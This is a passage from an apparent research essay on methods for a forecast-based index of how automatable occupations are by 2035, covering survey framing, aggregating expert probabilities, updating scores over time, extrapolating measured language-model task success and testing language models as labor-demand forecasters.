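Framing effects in the survey carry over to the index. Researchers should therefore randomly assign the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions, calculate a score from each group and publish both. If the receptionist's probabilities for 2035 were eight points lower in one group and eight points higher in the other, the expected share would be 70% in the first group and 86% in the second. Assuming independent tasks, the chance of full automation would nearly triple, from 12% to 32%, because it is the product of the task probabilities.

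Researchers should also calculate each expert's probability for the whole job before averaging across experts. Suppose one expert gives each of four independent tasks a 90% chance of automation and another gives each a 30% chance. Multiplying each expert's chances gives 66% and 1% for the whole job, which average 33%. Averaging first gives 60% per task, and so only 13% for the whole job. Calculating by expert requires each expert to rate every task in an occupation, so a survey that assigns tasks at random would not be enough. This method would let researchers report the range of experts' scores, as Adamczewski recommends for the survey dates.

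Past forecasts often gave dates that were too late for text and mathematics and too early for robots, so different tasks may need different corrections. For the receptionist, a correction might raise the first three probabilities to 97%, 95% and 90% and lower the one for luggage to 25%. The expected share would rise to 88%, but the highest possible chance of full automation would fall from 40% to 25%. Too few forecasts have come due to set such corrections precisely, so an index should also publish the uncorrected scores.

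### Updating the score

A score for 2035 should change as 2035 approaches, even if nobody changes their mind. If a task isn't automatable by year *s*, its probability for a later year *t* becomes

(F(*t*) − F(*s*)) / (1 − F(*s*))

If machines still couldn't carry the luggage in 2030, the probability that they could by 2035 would fall from 40% to (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 33%. If none of the four tasks were automatable by 2030, the receptionist's expected share for 2035 would fall from 78% to 63%. This adjustment is a starting point for new forecasts, because it is hard to establish that a task is not feasible.

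Scores can also change because the weights change. If a new time study found that luggage took 20% of the day and bookings 30%, the original 78% would become 73% even if the forecasts stayed the same. An index should therefore report how much of each change comes from new forecasts and how much from new weights or tasks. The exposure index in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) is a model for this. It is re-estimated on a schedule, so users can compare any two versions task by task. A forecast-based index should also survey a standing panel, as LEAP does.

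Jobs data would test the index only indirectly, since they also reflect adoption. According to Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation*, changes in hiring and wages have partly validated several methods of predicting automation by software and robots.

### When forecasters have already seen the scores

If forecasters know an occupation's exposure score, their forecasts may partly repeat it. Metaculus used exposure research to help choose the occupations for its hub, and it displays several published scores there for comparison. It reports that the forecasts agree with the exposure research in many cases. But this agreement is only weak evidence that either is right, because forecasters could have seen the scores before making their forecasts.

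Forecasts are more informative where they disagree with exposure scores. For example, warehouse workers have low exposure scores because their work is physical, but forecasters expect robots to replace some of them by 2035. Metaculus notes that exposure scores usually aren't meant as predictions.

The problem would get worse if forecasts fed into an exposure index that forecasters then consulted when updating their forecasts. The same opinion could be counted several times and look like growing agreement. A survey could measure the effect by showing the current index scores to a random half of its experts. It could also ask everyone for a forecast before showing them anything, then let them revise it.

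### Extrapolating from measured success

Researchers can also estimate dates by measuring how well AI does real tasks and extending the trend. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested 41 language models on 12,078 examples of 6,648 O\*NET tasks. They included only tasks with a substantial text component, for which GPT-4 had estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. People with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings of the results.

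Across all models, 60% of answers were good enough to use without edits. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The 27% figure is the closest to the AI Impacts standard.

The researchers modelled the chance of success, P, as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + δ*R* + β log₁₀ *T*

where *R* is the model's release date and *T* is how long the task takes a person. For tasks of about an hour and a half, the success rate of the best models rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, most of the tasks will have success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, or 78% to 91% if the work has to be better than an average worker's. An earlier version of the study, covered in ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026), projected 80% to 95% by 2029 for usable work.

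A machine's success rate at a task is different from the probability that the task is automatable. Even at a 90% success rate, a person still has to check every answer if nobody can tell which ones are unusable. To turn success rates into the curves used in the index, researchers would have to decide how reliable a machine must be at each task and estimate the chance of reaching that level by each year.

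The date depends heavily on the required reliability. Going from 60% to 70% in five quarters multiplies the odds of success by about 1.4 a year. At that pace, success on these tasks would reach 90% in 2029, 95% in 2031 and 99% in 2036. A hotel might accept 90% for drafting replies to reviews but want 99% for refunds.

Mertens and colleagues consider their projection a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. But their data end in 2025, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that progress has sped up since then, at least there.

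The study's results also can't serve as scores for whole occupations, because it left out purely physical tasks, which are most of what mechanics do. Success was highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%, and lowest in legal work, at 50%, but that doesn't mean mechanics are easier to replace than lawyers.

The test conditions were also easier than real work. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and the models didn't have to open files, use other software or ask a colleague questions. Longer projects give very different results. The College Fix's *Far from human level* reports on a Berkeley test with more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. Every AI agent tested, including Anthropic's Fable 5, had a success rate of 0% on the hardest tier.

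An index could combine measured success with expert forecasts. Measured success is better evidence for text tasks, where there are thousands of ratings and a visible trend. The index would have to rely on expert forecasts for physical work and long projects, which have no comparable trend to extend.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models could supply forecasts for 18,000 tasks far more cheaply than experts could. In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) tested how well three models predicted demand for workers, measured by an index of job postings in 55 US sectors. The models were trained on text up to late 2023 and forecast 2024 and 2025. The researchers compared them with a simple moving average, which predicts that the next value will equal the mean of the last three.

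The typical errors below are the square roots of the average squared errors, in index points:

| Forecasts | Best language model setup | Moving average |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 26 | 39 |
| Quarterly | 35 | 23 |

The models did better on yearly forecasts and worse on quarterly ones. The yearly result overstates the models' skill because it comes from the best of nine combinations of model and prompt, and the benchmark is a three-year average, which is slow to react when hiring changes. Some combinations failed badly when the researchers asked for growth multipliers instead of index values, because a few extreme answers made the average error enormous.

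The role assigned to the model in the prompt also affected accuracy. With the simplest forecasting prompt, a model told to answer as a human resources manager made smaller errors on yearly postings than one told to answer as an AI researcher. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models could forecast.

The study also shows how easily such tests can go wrong. On a second dataset, about AI-related jobs, the models did better on a five-year forecast than on a two-year one. Osborn and colleagues attribute this to leakage, since the longer period included years covered by the models' training data.

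Leakage would be harder to avoid in forecasts of automatability. A language model has probably read Frey and Osborne's scores, the AI Impacts dates and many articles about both, so its forecasts could repeat them while seeming independent. Job postings also reflect demand for workers rather than whether their work can be automated. A fairer test would have the model forecast success rates on specific work tasks, then compare those forecasts with the results of systems released after its training ended.
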